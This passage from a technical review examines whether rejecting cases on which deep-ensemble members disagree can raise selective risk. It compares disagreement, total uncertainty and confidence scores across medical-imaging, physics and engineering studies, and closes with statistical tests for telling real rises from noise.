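| Scans | Error rate of an average member | Error rate of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Members split | 36.7% | 10% |
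| Members agree | 20% | 20% |
| All | 28.3% | 15% |

Rejecting the scans on which the members split would lower an average member's selective risk from 28.3% to 20%, but it raises the ensemble's from 15% to 20%. Although disagreement correctly identified the scans on which a single member is unreliable, the ensemble had already corrected most of the members' errors on those scans.

In *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter*, Ding, Cao and Luo (2023) located where this correction happens. They trained ensembles of five models on three image datasets and three text datasets. They computed the spread of the members' probabilities for each test case and split the cases at the median spread. They built one hybrid that used the ensemble on the half with more disagreement and a single member on the rest, and another that did the reverse.

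On all six datasets, the first hybrid's risk-coverage curve almost matched the full ensemble's, while the second hybrid's almost matched a single member's. Nearly all of the ensemble's advantage therefore came from the contested half. The comparison gave similar results with three other network designs, a subset of ImageNet and an ensemble of 20.

For the Brier loss, the improvement is exactly equal to the disagreement. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, state the identity for each input:

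$$\text{average Brier loss of the members}-\text{Brier loss of the ensemble}=\text{variance of the members' probabilities}$$

For the scan with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the members' losses average 0.44 and the ensemble's loss is 0.32 if the tumour is malignant. If it is benign, the figures are 0.84 and 0.72. Averaging the predictions lowers the loss by 0.12 either way, which is the Brier disagreement in the first table. A high variance therefore means that averaging has helped a lot on this input compared with picking a member at random, but it does not determine how large the remaining loss is.

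None of this proves that contested cases end up with a lower error rate than the others. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the half with less disagreement may have gained little from averaging because it had few errors to correct. They also found that a single member's most confident predictions had a consistently higher error rate on contested inputs than on uncontested ones. The ensemble's curve rises at first only if averaging corrects enough of those extra errors to bring the contested slice's error rate below the overall rate. Averaging did so in the invented example because most splits were two to one in favour of the right answer.

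### Too few members

Most deep ensembles have about five members, and five predictions give only a rough estimate of spread. If the predictions were normally distributed, the sample variance of five would have a standard error of about 71% of the true variance. With 20 members, it would still be 32%. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* raises the same concern about the small ensembles that are practical for large engineering models.

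If the system counts votes instead of comparing probabilities, many cases receive the same score. Five members choosing between two classes can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives only three levels of disagreement and at most three coverages above zero. In the example of 1,000 cases, a hospital using these scores could not reject only the worst part of the high-disagreement slice.

The ensembles in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) abstain unless the vote is lopsided enough to pass a statistical test. With five members, they rejected every case on all seven datasets, including those on which all five agreed. Five coin flips come out the same way 1 time in 16, or 6.25%, so a unanimous vote of five fails a test at the usual 5% level. The share rejected fell to between 2.6% and 29.1% with ten members, depending on the dataset, and to between 1.4% and 16.5% with 20.

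A small ensemble gives a noisy estimate of the spread. If cases with a larger true spread are wrong more often, this noise brings the slices' error rates closer together but doesn't reverse their order on average. The weaker ranking is less able to offset the effects of ambiguity and shared mistakes, and chance alone can more easily make the error rate rise.

### What disagreement adds to the members' own uncertainty

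Many people expect disagreement to reveal when an input is unlike the training data, in a way that no single network can. Abe and colleagues tested this with five-member ensembles, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They compared the variance among the members' predictions on ordinary test images with the variance on images that came from other collections or had blur or fog added.

The variance was higher on the unfamiliar images, as expected, but the individual members were also less certain about them. When the researchers compared familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same. The differences were either a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. Disagreement therefore adds little information about whether an image is unfamiliar once the members' own uncertainty is known.

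The experiment concerned unfamiliar data and did not measure selective risk. Its results suggest that member uncertainty and disagreement tend to rise together. When they do, the two scores reject many of the same cases, so rejecting on disagreement may raise selective risk only slightly or not at all.

To find out what the variance measures, if not unfamiliarity, Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network of about the same accuracy. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single small network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. Since the improvement from averaging equals the variance, the ensemble's members disagree most on the images where a larger network would also do better.

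In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) proved a version of this for random feature models, which resemble networks in which only the last layer is trained. They assumed that each model has more features than training examples, so it can fit its training data perfectly. The average of infinitely many such models makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide one. The variance among the members is therefore the expected squared distance between a member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's prediction. Dern and colleagues conclude that this variance measures the effect of adding capacity and doesn't, in general, match any conventional notion of uncertainty.

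The theorem covers regression with simplified models, so it does not establish what happens in a deep classifier. But it is consistent with Inoue's shared mistakes. If nothing in the training data indicated that the small region belongs to class A, an infinitely wide model trained on the same data may also label it B. Every ensemble member would then be wrong about the region despite closely matching the infinitely wide model.

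### Ensembles beat single networks without having monotone curves

There is strong evidence that ensembles are good at selective prediction. Ding and colleagues proved that, under three assumptions, an ensemble has a lower selective risk than any one of its members at every coverage below some limit. They assume that

- the inputs are of two kinds, "definite" ones on which all members give identical probabilities and "ambiguous" ones on which the probabilities vary;
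- among a member's most confident predictions, those on ambiguous inputs are wrong more often;
- a single member is sometimes almost certain on inputs of both kinds.

The proof uses the fact that an average can be close to 1 only if every member is. For five members to average 0.99, each must be at 0.95 or higher. This rarely happens on ambiguous inputs, where Ding and colleagues show that the chance of $M$ members averaging above $t$ is at most a constant times $(1-t)^M$. With five members, halving $1-t$ divides this bound by 32. The ensemble's most confident predictions are therefore mostly on definite inputs, where it is wrong less often.

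The theorem doesn't establish how large the range of coverage is, but on five of the six datasets in the experiments, the ensemble had a lower selective risk than a single member at every coverage. On the sixth, a set of sentence pairs with only about 400 test examples, the ensemble's risk was slightly higher near 30% and 90% coverage.

This result compares two curves at the same coverage, so it doesn't rule out a rise in the ensemble's own curve. Suppose a single network has selective risks of 13%, 14% and 7% at coverages of 100%, 80% and 50%. The ensemble in the three-slice example has 9%, 10% and 4%. Its selective risk is lower at all three coverages, but still rises from 9% to 10% when it rejects the first 20% of predictions.

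The theorem also concerns a different score. Ding and colleagues ranked cases by the highest average probability, which reflects total uncertainty, including both disagreement between members and uncertainty in each member's prediction. Disagreement helps in their proof because it pulls the average away from 1, but the proof does not cover a system that uses disagreement alone.

### Total uncertainty gives the better order

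Hofman and colleagues worked out which part of an ensemble's uncertainty a selective predictor should use. They judged an uncertainty score by the area under the curve of average loss against the share of cases rejected, where lower is better. They proved that the expected area is lowest when the system ranks cases by expected loss, the order that Franc and colleagues had already shown to be best at each coverage.

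The true probabilities are unknown, so the ensemble has to estimate the expected loss used in this ranking. One way is to treat each member in turn as if it were right and average the results. On the scan where the members give malignancy probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the ensemble's label is malignant. The probability that this label is wrong is 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7, depending on the member. The average is 0.4, which is the total uncertainty for zero-one loss in the first table. Disagreement is this total minus the average error probability that the members assign to their own preferred labels. The subtraction removes the errors due to ambiguity, which a selective predictor needs to count.

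They tested the result on two datasets with random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. One task was to identify the type of forest cover on a plot of land, and the other was to name a poker hand. The table gives the area for the error rate, averaged over three runs.

| Rejection score | Forest cover | Poker hands |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty, zero-one | 0.204 | 0.156 |
| Total uncertainty, entropy | 0.234 | 0.171 |
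| Average member uncertainty, zero-one | 0.225 | 0.236 |
| Average member uncertainty, entropy | 0.243 | 0.233 |
| Disagreement, zero-one | 0.233 | 0.193 |
| Disagreement, entropy (mutual information) | 0.276 | 0.224 |

Total uncertainty had the lowest area on both datasets when it matched the loss, so leaving out either disagreement or average member uncertainty raised the area. Mutual information, the most commonly used disagreement score, had the highest area on forest cover. On poker hands, both disagreement scores did better than average member uncertainty, so disagreement does help identify errors. However, these areas average over all coverages, so they don't show whether any curve rose at its first rejections.

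Hofman and colleagues add that researchers often judge disagreement measures by rejection curves, even though these measures are not suited to rejection. In an earlier version of the work, *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), they noted that their measures of total uncertainty all give the same ranking when there are only two classes.

Ranking predictions by total uncertainty is best only if the ensemble's probabilities are accurate, as Hofman and colleagues acknowledge. When all members make the same confident mistake, both parts of total uncertainty are low. In Inoue's experiment, the 43 shared mistakes were in the most confident tenth, so a threshold on total uncertainty would have accepted them too.

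Disagreement is still useful for recognising unfamiliar inputs. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports that in a deep ensemble trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, mutual information was on average 3.2 times as high on CIFAR-10 images as on CIFAR-100 images, and that it was more informative than total entropy for telling the two datasets apart. Disagreement may therefore suit someone mainly worried about unfamiliar inputs, but recognising an unfamiliar input is not the same as recognising a wrong prediction.

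### Disagreement as the reject score in a thyroid study

In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) used mutual information as their main reject score and compared it with alternatives. They trained ensembles of five models on 5,000 ultrasound images of thyroid lumps. Their system first sends every image with high mutual information to a radiologist. For the rest, it recommends a needle biopsy if the probability of cancer is high, suggests no biopsy if it is low, and sends the image to the radiologist if it is in between.

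This last step catches images like scan A, on which the members' predictions agree but are all uncertain. With both steps, the system sent 31% of the images to a radiologist and suggested no biopsy for 14 of the 3,574 malignant ones, or 0.4%.

Mutual information was worse at ranking errors than both the variance of the predictions and a score based on the highest average probability. The result for the highest probability agrees with Hofman and colleagues. The result for variance is more surprising, because variance also measures disagreement and usually ranks cases in much the same order as mutual information. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compared mutual information with the standard deviation on DNA tasks and found rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of 0.85 to 0.98, where 1 means identical order.

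Variance and mutual information differ mainly in how they treat confident predictions. If two members give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, the variance is 0.0020 and the mutual information is 0.022. If they give 0.55 and 0.45, the variance is slightly higher, 0.0025, but the mutual information is only 0.005. Mutual information therefore ranks the first case as much more uncertain, although both members are confident and agree on the label. This may be why mutual information ranked errors less well in the thyroid study, but Sadib and colleagues did not test that explanation.

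With its thresholds unchanged, the system sent 83.7% of 614 images from another collection to a radiologist, and the calibration error rose from 1.4% to 19.0%. Sending so many unfamiliar images for review was cautious, but it left little of the work automated.

### Learning the order from labelled cases

Franc and colleagues' idea of training a second model to predict a classifier's loss also applies to an ensemble. In the three-slice example, such a model could learn that moderate disagreement goes with a 20% error rate and high disagreement with 5%. Rejecting by predicted loss would then remove the moderate slice first.

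Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) propose such a rule for medical images in *DEGRE*. After training the ensemble, they run it on separate validation images and record whether each prediction was right. A small network then learns to predict errors from the highest average probability and a measure of disagreement, and its output replaces the usual uncertainty score. On twelve datasets of X-ray, CT and MRI images, the area under the risk-coverage curve was on average 68.2% lower than for a standard ensemble with a confidence threshold.

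It is unclear how much of the gain comes from disagreement. The abstract describes the second number as variance, but the paper's formula is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty, not disagreement alone. With two classes, such as bleeding or no bleeding, this entropy ranks cases by uncertainty in the same order as the highest probability does, so it adds no information. The learned rule could then beat a confidence threshold only by rejecting some confident predictions before less confident ones. That would help if the ensemble had a cluster of confident mistakes, but the rule would not be using disagreement.

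Some of the reported gains also come from few images. For one set of head CT scans, the area fell from 0.0334 to 0.0089 with an ensemble of five members. All the rejection rates for that dataset are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a test set of about 30 scans. With so few scans, a single error can change the area a lot. On a larger set of brain haemorrhage scans, the area fell from 0.0221 to 0.0043, but at the thresholds the researchers chose, accuracy on accepted scans rose only from 94.8% to 95.4%, while the share rejected rose from 4.6% to 7.4%.

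Nguyen Hong and colleagues warn that a learned rule's performance also depends on the quality of the validation set and that a change in the data can harm it. If the ensemble is usually right about a hospital's validation scans even when its members disagree, the rule will learn to accept scans on which they disagree. It would still accept them after the hospital bought a new scanner, even if the members now disagreed because the images were unlike their training data.

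## What measured rejection curves show

Whether rejecting more predictions raises an ensemble's error rate in practice depends on where its errors lie in real data. Several groups have tested this by measuring accuracy at different levels of rejection. Most plot accuracy among accepted predictions, which is one minus selective risk, so selective risk rises wherever their curves fall as the system rejects more.

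Selective risk does not rise at the first rejections in any of the ensemble results discussed here, so the case for an initial rise rests on the mechanism behind the three-slice example and on indirect evidence. There is better evidence for rises at later rejections, the clearest of which comes from ensembles trained on American eye scans and tested on Indian ones.

### Indirect evidence on disagreement scores

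The closest evidence for an early rise comes from the worn-bearing ensemble, which averages a random forest, a boosted set of decision trees and a logistic regression. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues first measured disagreement as the average KL divergence between each model's prediction and the ensemble's average. This is the disagreement term in the entropy split, better known as mutual information. They dropped the score after early tests because the error rate did not rise steadily with it and it added nothing to the other scores they were using.

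A disagreement score reacts to differences over classes that do not affect the final label. Suppose three models each give a 70% probability to a fault in a bearing's inner ring. The first puts the other 30% on a healthy bearing, the second on an outer-ring fault and the third on a ball fault. The disagreement is 0.33, although the models agree about the label and how likely it is. On another recording, the models choose between an inner-ring and an outer-ring fault, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 for the inner ring. Their average is close to a tie, but the disagreement is only 0.03. Lowering a threshold on disagreement would therefore reject the first recording long before the second. With only two classes, models that agree on the probability of the label cannot disagree about the rest, because it all goes to the other class.

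Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues give no rejection curve for the abandoned score, and an unsteady error rate alone does not establish that selective risk rose.

By contrast, rejecting more predictions tended to lower selective risk in *MetaErr* (2026), as users expect. The paper compared several scores, including BALD (another name for mutual information), on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For every score except a random one, accuracy among accepted predictions tended to fall as coverage grew.

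The paper's explanation is that a system that makes more predictions has more chances to be wrong. This would explain a rise in the joint error rate, but not in selective risk. Random selection also makes more predictions as coverage grows, but its accuracy stayed the same. Rejecting more predictions lowered selective risk for the other scores because they ranked wrong predictions as more uncertain than right ones.

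### Steady declines on familiar data

The most explicit report of a steady improvement comes from particle physics. Hadrons are particles made of quarks, and a new one shows up as a peak in a measured energy spectrum. Physicists try to work out which "poles", points where the equations for the collision become infinite, produced the peak. The number and type of poles indicate what kind of particle it is. In *Learning Pole Structures of Hadronic States using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Frohnert, Sombillo and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble to count the poles of each of three types from the shape of the spectrum. Each member of the ensemble is a chain of three classifiers, one per type, with each passing its answer to the next.

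Frohnert and colleagues used 350,000 simulated spectra covering 35 combinations of poles. With no predictions rejected, the ensemble counted the first type of pole correctly in 97% of cases and each of the other two in 86%. The uncertainty score was the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty, added up along the chain. They report that accuracy among accepted predictions "steadily improves" as they reject more, reaching nearly 95% after only a small fraction is rejected. Using the highest average probability as the score gave a similar curve.

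The same simulator produced the training and test spectra, and the ensemble's uncertainty closely matched its accuracy, so a steady decline in selective risk would be expected. The ensemble was then applied to measured spectra of a particle whose pole structure physicists still dispute. Without an agreed answer, nobody can calculate an error rate for those predictions, so the steady improvement has been shown only on simulated data.

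Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, used a much smaller set of real images. They classified 917 images of single cervical cells as normal or abnormal, using two compact networks and an ensemble that averages the two. The score was the highest average probability after temperature scaling. They split the images into five parts and tested on each part in turn, using networks trained on the other four, so every image was tested once.

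| | Better single network | Ensemble of two |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk at full coverage | 3.38% (31 errors) | 2.73% (25 errors) |
| Highest coverage with no errors | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Selective risk averaged over coverages, mean of the five parts | 0.45% | 0.22% |
| Abnormal cells labelled normal, at full coverage | 10 | 14 |
| Expected calibration error | 2.5% | 3.4% |

All 25 of the ensemble's errors were among the roughly 250 least confident predictions, so about one in ten of those was wrong. Rejecting them brought both selective risk and the joint error rate to zero. The figures of 18.3% and 72.8% each depend on a single image, the one on which the model made its most confident mistake, so the large difference between them is less reliable than a comparison of averages over all coverages. The ensemble had the lower average in all five parts.

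The ensemble ranked its predictions better even though its calibration was worse. Albzour and Lam attribute both results to averaging, which pulls confidence towards the middle of the scale and also lowers it when either network makes a confident mistake. They point out that the curve gives all errors equal weight. The ensemble missed four more abnormal cells than the single network, and missed abnormal cells are the more serious errors in cancer screening.

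A broader comparison gives less detail about each curve. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared 23 ways of estimating uncertainty. Their deep ensemble had ten members, and they ranked predictions by total uncertainty. They report the area under the curve of accuracy against the share rejected. One minus this area is the selective risk averaged over all coverages:

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
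|---|---|---|
| Single network | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Deep ensemble, ten networks | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Dropout, 100 passes | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| Ten final layers on one shared network | 9.8% | 0.6% |

The deep ensemble had the lowest average risk on ImageNet and tied with two related methods for the lowest on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it improved on a single network by less than a percentage point and took about eight times as long to train. Two methods that need less computation to get many predictions, dropout and a shared network with ten final layers, did worse there than the single network. Average risk combines the error rate at full coverage with the quality of the ranking, so it can't be used to tell which of the two caused these differences, or whether any method's error rate rose at some point as more predictions were rejected.

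The benchmark also includes a score that depends more heavily on the spread of the members' predictions. It used ten networks trained in the same way and the same averaged prediction, but ranked images by the highest entropy that any weighted average of the ten could have. On ImageNet the average selective risk was 6.9%, compared with 6.5% for the entropy of the plain average. This small difference agrees with the earlier finding on random forests that total uncertainty ranks predictions better than scores that emphasise disagreement.

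Some studies report only one point on the curve. *Leveraging Uncertainty from Deep Learning for Trustworthy Materials Discovery Workflows* (2020) classified samples of materials and rejected the 10% with the most uncertain predictions. Selective risk was then about 1.5% for a deep ensemble and 3.5% for two other methods. This is good evidence that the ensemble was the best choice at 90% coverage, but it doesn't show whether risk rose or fell as coverage dropped from 100% to 90%.

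### Five scores on one ensemble

The worn-bearing study allows a cleaner comparison of scores, because Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues applied five of them to the same predictions. They trained the ensemble on recordings made at 600 and 800 revolutions per minute and tested it on 5,859 short segments recorded at 1,000. The four classes were a healthy bearing and three kinds of fault. At full coverage, the ensemble was wrong on 59.4% of the test cases.

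After abandoning the KL score, they measured disagreement as the share of the three models whose top prediction differs from the ensemble's label. This measure ignores differences over unlikely classes, but it can take only four values. Where many cases tied, they calculated the selective risk expected from rejecting among them at random.

| Score | Selective risk at 50% coverage | Selective risk averaged over all coverages |
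|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average | 44.2% | 39.2% |
| Entropy plus vote disagreement | 44.4% | 39.7% |
| Highest average probability | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Gap between the two highest probabilities | 49.7% | 42.2% |
| Vote disagreement | 47.9% | 44.5% |

All five scores lowered selective risk substantially, despite the unfamiliar speed and an error rate above one half. Entropy did best, and vote disagreement had the highest average risk. But at 50% coverage, vote disagreement did better than the gap between the top two probabilities, so the ranking of the scores depends partly on how much the system rejects.

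Disagreement helped to find errors among the cases with low entropy. In the lower-entropy half of the test set, the ensemble was wrong on 63.7% of cases where at least one model voted differently, and on 28.2% of cases where all three agreed. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues also tested setting a threshold on both scores. At each coverage, they chose the pair of thresholds that gave the fewest errors on the test set itself, which gave the combination an unfair advantage. Even so, the average selective risk was less than 0.005 percentage points lower than with entropy alone.

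The error rate was highest for test cases with mid-range entropy, not for those with the most. When the researchers sorted the cases by entropy and divided them into ten equal groups, the error rate was 15.5% in the most certain group, peaked at 84.5% in the fifth, and was between 71% and 78% in the five most uncertain groups.

This order is imperfect, but selective risk still fell as the system rejected these groups in turn. Each of the five most uncertain groups had an error rate above the 59.4% average for all cases, so rejecting them lowered the risk to 44.2%. Rejecting the fifth group would then lower it to about 34%. It would have been better to reject that group first.

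The lowest average risk in the main comparison, 37.7%, came from using the logistic regression alone, with its own confidence as the score. It was wrong on 42.1% of all cases, far fewer than the ensemble, because it was more accurate at the new speed. Rejecting the less confident half of its predictions didn't help, since its selective risk at 50% coverage was slightly higher, at 42.5%. The ensemble's risk fell by 15 percentage points over the same range, to almost the same value as the logistic regression's. A model that makes few errors at full coverage can therefore have a low average over the curve, even if its confidence is of no use at the coverage a user has in mind.

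In another experiment in the same study, however, disagreement between models gave a lower average selective risk than entropy. One model received features of the vibration over time, and a second received its frequencies. The researchers combined the two and scored each case by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their predictions, which for two equally weighted models is the same as mutual information. On the standard split, the average selective risk was 28.7% with this score and 36.5% with the entropy of the combined model. In a harder test, it was 54.2% with disagreement and 73.4% with entropy.

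Disagreement may work better here because the two models use different evidence, unlike the members of an ordinary deep ensemble, and so are less likely to make the same mistake. This is a conjecture, and the results come from few recordings. The main test used only four, one per class, and cut each into overlapping segments, so the 5,859 cases are far from independent.

### Ensembles that predict numbers

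In regression, if each ensemble member outputs only a single number, the spread of the members' predictions is the only uncertainty score available. A user can choose total uncertainty only if the members also learn to predict how large their errors are likely to be.

Suppose five models predict patients' medical costs for the coming year. For one group of patients, the predictions are within $100 of each other, but all are about $3,000 too low because the data contain no record of planned operations. For another group, the predictions have a standard deviation of $1,500, but their average is $500 from the true cost. A threshold on the spread rejects the second group first. If the groups are equally large, this raises the root mean squared error of the average prediction from about $2,150 to about $3,000.

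As with the Brier loss, the spread measures the error that averaging removes, which can differ from the error that remains. In the second group, an average member would have a root mean squared error of about $1,580, which averaging would reduce to $500. Rejection curves measured on classifiers with entropy as the score are not evidence that the spread identifies a regression ensemble's largest errors.

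### Eye scans from another country

The studies that found steady declines in error rate mostly tested models on data like their training data. Ståhl, Falkman and colleagues (2020) warned in *Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning* that nobody could yet build AI systems that work well in situations very different from those they were trained on. Rejection is supposed to protect users in such situations by sending unfamiliar cases to a person, but it can do so only if the uncertainty scores still identify the likely errors.

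Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, tested selective prediction on photographs of the retina. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and the task was to decide whether a patient's retinopathy was at least moderate, the point at which guidelines call for a specialist. The system scored each image by total uncertainty, measured by entropy, and referred the most uncertain images to an expert. The researchers then measured accuracy on the rest.

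In the first test, called Severity Shift, the training images showed moderate retinopathy at worst. The test images were 3,524 photographs of severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced stages, so every error was a missed case. Band and colleagues report that accuracy rose monotonically as the system referred more images, so selective risk never rose. A network with dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half of the images, while an ordinary single network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more.

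These images were new to the models but not especially hard to classify. Many signs of severe retinopathy are stronger versions of the signs of moderate retinopathy. Band and colleagues were surprised by how well the models performed. Unfamiliar data therefore does not by itself make selective risk rise.

The second test, Country Shift, had a different outcome. The researchers trained the models on 35,126 American images and tested them on 2,929 images from India, which came from different patients and cameras and were much noisier. They compared twelve methods, six that use a single model and six that use an ensemble of three. The deep ensemble combines ordinary networks. The other ensembles combine Bayesian networks, which learn a range of plausible weights instead of a single set, and they differ in how they approximate that range. The table gives selective risk when the system refers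 none, 50% or 70% of the images.

| Method | American images: 0%, 50%, 70% referred | Indian images: 0%, 50%, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 11.4%, 4.1%, 3.5% | 13.8%, 12.4%, 14.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 9.7%, 2.8%, 2.1% | 12.5%, 7.6%, 9.9% |
| Dropout ensemble | 8.4%, 2.2%, 1.6% | 12.4%, 12.0%, 12.3% |
| Function-space ensemble | 9.4%, 2.9%, 2.2% | 11.1%, 8.9%, 10.2% |
| Mean-field ensemble | 12.2%, 4.6%, 3.3% | 13.0%, 6.3%, 6.0% |
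| Rank-1 ensemble | 10.7%, 3.1%, 2.4% | 11.7%, 6.5%, 6.2% |
| Radial ensemble | 25.8%, 16.6%, 14.1% | 31.0%, 20.2%, 13.3% |

On the American images, selective risk fell for every method when referral rose from zero to 50%, and again from 50% to 70%. On the Indian images, it fell for all twelve methods between zero and 50%, but then rose for six of them between 50% and 70%. Those six include three of the ensembles and the single ordinary network, whose selective risk was higher at 70% referral than with no referral.

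The slice rule gives the error rates behind this rise for the deep ensemble: about 17% on the half of the images it was least certain about, about 4% on the next fifth, and 9.9% on the 30% it was most certain about. Referring the middle group therefore removed mostly correct predictions and left confident mistakes behind. Over the same steps, the joint error rate fell from 12.5% to 3.8% and then to 3.0%, so it does not show the rise. The selective risks at 50% and 70% each have a reported uncertainty of about one percentage point, which makes the exact size of the ensemble's rise uncertain, but the rise is more credible because several methods show the same pattern.

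A good rejection curve on American images did not predict a good one on Indian images. The dropout ensemble had the lowest selective risk on American images at all three levels of referral. On Indian images, its risk barely changed as more images were referred, so referring images at random would have worked almost as well. The mean-field ensemble was one of the weakest methods on American images, but it had the lowest risk of all on Indian images once 70% of them were referred.

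The dropout ensemble's selective risk may have fallen and then risen, even though its figures are flat. With two classes, the first images referred have probabilities close to 50%, so the model is normally wrong on about half of them. If this were true of the first 5%, referring them would lower the selective risk from 12.4% to about 10.4%. The risk would then have had to rise again to reach 12.0% after half the images were referred.

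### What the retinopathy researchers mean by a decline

Band and colleagues describe the Country Shift result more harshly than these error rates suggest. They write that most methods fail, because performance declines as the system refers more images, and that referring images by uncertainty is no better than referring them at random. They base this on the area under the ROC curve (AUC), computed on the images the system keeps. This AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher probability of disease to a randomly chosen diseased eye than to a randomly chosen healthy one. The ROC curve discussed earlier instead measured how well an uncertainty score separates right from wrong predictions.

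For the deep ensemble, the AUC on Indian images fell from 94.2% to 91.2% after 50% referral and to 67.4% after 70%. AUC was lower at 50% referral than at full coverage for nine of the twelve methods, all except the mean-field network, its ensemble and the rank-1 ensemble. But the error rate at 50% referral fell for all twelve.

Selective risk and AUC can diverge because referral changes which images remain. Suppose a system has kept 100 images, 90 of diseased eyes and 10 of healthy ones, and gives all of them a 99% probability of disease. Its selective risk is 10%, which may look acceptable. Its AUC is 50%, no better than chance, because it gives healthy and diseased eyes the same probability. A steep fall in AUC alongside a moderate error rate can therefore indicate that nearly all the remaining errors are of one type.

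Measured by selective risk, the deep ensemble performed better than the comparison with random referral suggests. Ranking by uncertainty reduced its risk to 7.6% at 50% referral, whereas random referral would have left it at about 12.5%. For the dropout ensemble, the comparison is fair by either measure.

Band and colleagues are right that the usual check would have missed the problem. Britain's National Health Service recommends that an automated system detect at least 85% of diseased eyes and clear at least 80% of healthy ones. Only the dropout methods met this standard on the American images, but nearly all the methods met it on the Indian images. A hospital that relied on this test would have concluded that the models worked better in India, although their uncertainty predicted their mistakes much less well there.

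Small, deliberate changes to an input can also make a wrong prediction look certain. Like data from a new camera or country, they can spoil the ordering of predictions by uncertainty.

### Where rises occur

Across these studies, selective risk fell most dependably when the score was total uncertainty or the highest average probability and the test data resembled the training data. The hadron ensemble and all twelve methods on American eye scans are examples. Selective risk was more likely to rise when the test data differed from the training data, but it did not rise on the severe retinopathy images, and the bearing ensemble's selective risk still fell by 15 points at an unfamiliar speed.

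The documented rises in error rate mostly come after the system has rejected many cases. They appeared beyond 50% referral on the Indian eye scans and at high rejection rates in the citation networks described earlier. For many of the groups that Jones and colleagues studied, the error rate also fell before it rose. The likely cause in all of these is mistakes among the cases that the score ranks as most certain, which become a larger share of the accepted predictions as the system rejects everything else.

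The error rate rises at the first rejections only if the predictions that the score ranks as least certain are mostly correct. This is rare for a two-class model with a confidence score, but not necessarily rare for disagreement scores or tasks with many classes.

Few published results could reveal an early rise in selective risk with a disagreement score. Most comparisons of such scores report only the area under the curve, which an early rise hardly affects. In the three-slice example, rejecting the first fifth of predictions raises selective risk from 9% to 10%. Compared with a curve that stays at 9% over that range, this adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the average over all coverages.

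## Telling a real rise from sampling noise

A rise of one percentage point, like the one in the three-slice example, can easily appear by chance in a small test set. A measured curve is also jagged even when the true curve is smooth, because each rejection removes a whole case. With 90 errors in 1,000 cases, rejecting one correct prediction raises the risk from 9% to 9.01%, and rejecting one error lowers it to 8.91%. If 30% of the least certain predictions are wrong, seven in ten of those rejections raise the measured risk. The curve still falls overall, because each drop is about ten times as large as each rise.

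The noise gets worse as coverage shrinks. With $k$ accepted cases and a true selective risk of $R$, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{k}}$$

If the true error rate among accepted cases is 4%, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.6 percentage points with 1,000 accepted cases and 2.8 points with 50. With 50 cases, one more error raises the estimate by two points.

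Suppose a system has made one error in 50 accepted cases. The exact 95% interval, known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, ends at the error rates that would make this count surprisingly low or surprisingly high. At the upper limit, the chance of at most one error is 2.5%:

$$(1-p)^{50}+50\,p\,(1-p)^{49}=0.025\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx 10.6\%$$

The lower limit is 0.05%, the true risk at which the chance of at least one error is 2.5%. A measured risk of 2% is compatible with a true risk five times as high. In the table of ten scans, the zero risk at 60% coverage comes from six scans, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 46% for the true risk.

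*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses a cruder bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which puts an error rate estimated from 50 accepted cases within 19 percentage points of the true rate with 95% probability. The paper focuses on moderate coverage because estimates at very low coverage are unstable.

Coverage is uncertain too. Rabanser and Papernot note that if a user picks a threshold on $m$ validation cases to reach coverage $c$, the actual coverage will typically miss the target by about $\sqrt{c(1-c)/m}$. For a target of 80% and 500 validation cases, that is 1.8 percentage points.

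### Comparing the rejected slice with the kept cases

In the three-slice example, rejecting the 200 cases with high disagreement raises selective risk from 9% to 10%. Comparing separate intervals around these two figures is a misleading way to check whether the rise is noise, because 800 cases belong to both groups and the estimates are therefore correlated. The intervals run from about 7% to 11% and from 8% to 12%, and their heavy overlap makes the rise look like noise.

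A better test is to compare the error rate of the rejected slice with that of the kept cases, since the two groups don't overlap. By the slice rule, selective risk rises exactly when the rejected slice has the lower error rate. Here, the rejected slice has 10 errors in 200 cases (5%), and the kept cases have 80 errors in 800 (10%).

If the slice were no different from the rest, it would contain 18 of the 90 errors on average, and the chance of it containing 10 or fewer would be 1.5%. Fisher's exact test also counts equally unlikely results in the other direction, which raises the probability to 2.7%. This is below the usual 5% limit, so the rise is probably real.

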